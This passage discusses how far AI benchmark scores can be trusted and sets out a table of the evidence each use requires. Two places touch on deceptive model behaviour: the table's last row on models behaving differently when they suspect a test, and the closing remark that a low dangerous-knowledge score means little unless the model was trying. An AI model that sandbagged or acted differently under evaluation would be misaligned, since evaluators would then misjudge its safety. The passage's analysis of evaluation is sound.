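Chollet accepts that a score on a task is the right measure if the system is only needed for that task, as specified. Wider uses need stronger evidence. Even for a single task, the model has to handle new examples. A model that processes a company's invoices, for instance, will receive invoices that were not in its training data.

| Use of the score | Evidence needed |
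|---|---|
| Automating a fixed task, such as sorting invoices | Accuracy on a fresh sample of the same work |
| Choosing a model to adapt to a known type of task | Fresh questions, after equal preparation for every model |
| Relying on a model while conditions change | Repeated tests on recent cases, with separate tests of rare and costly ones |
| Predicting performance on tasks that nobody prepared the model for | Tests of unfamiliar kinds, or of subjects left out of training |
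| Predicting whether a model will behave safely in real use | Varied situations, and evidence that it behaves the same when it does not suspect a test |

In the first two cases, it doesn't matter that the model trained on similar tasks, as long as the test questions themselves are new.

In tests of dangerous knowledge, a high score is a reason for concern even if the test questions were in the training data, because correct instructions for making a weapon are just as dangerous whether the model memorised them or worked them out. A low score is reassuring only about the kinds of help that the test covered, and only if the model was trying to answer.
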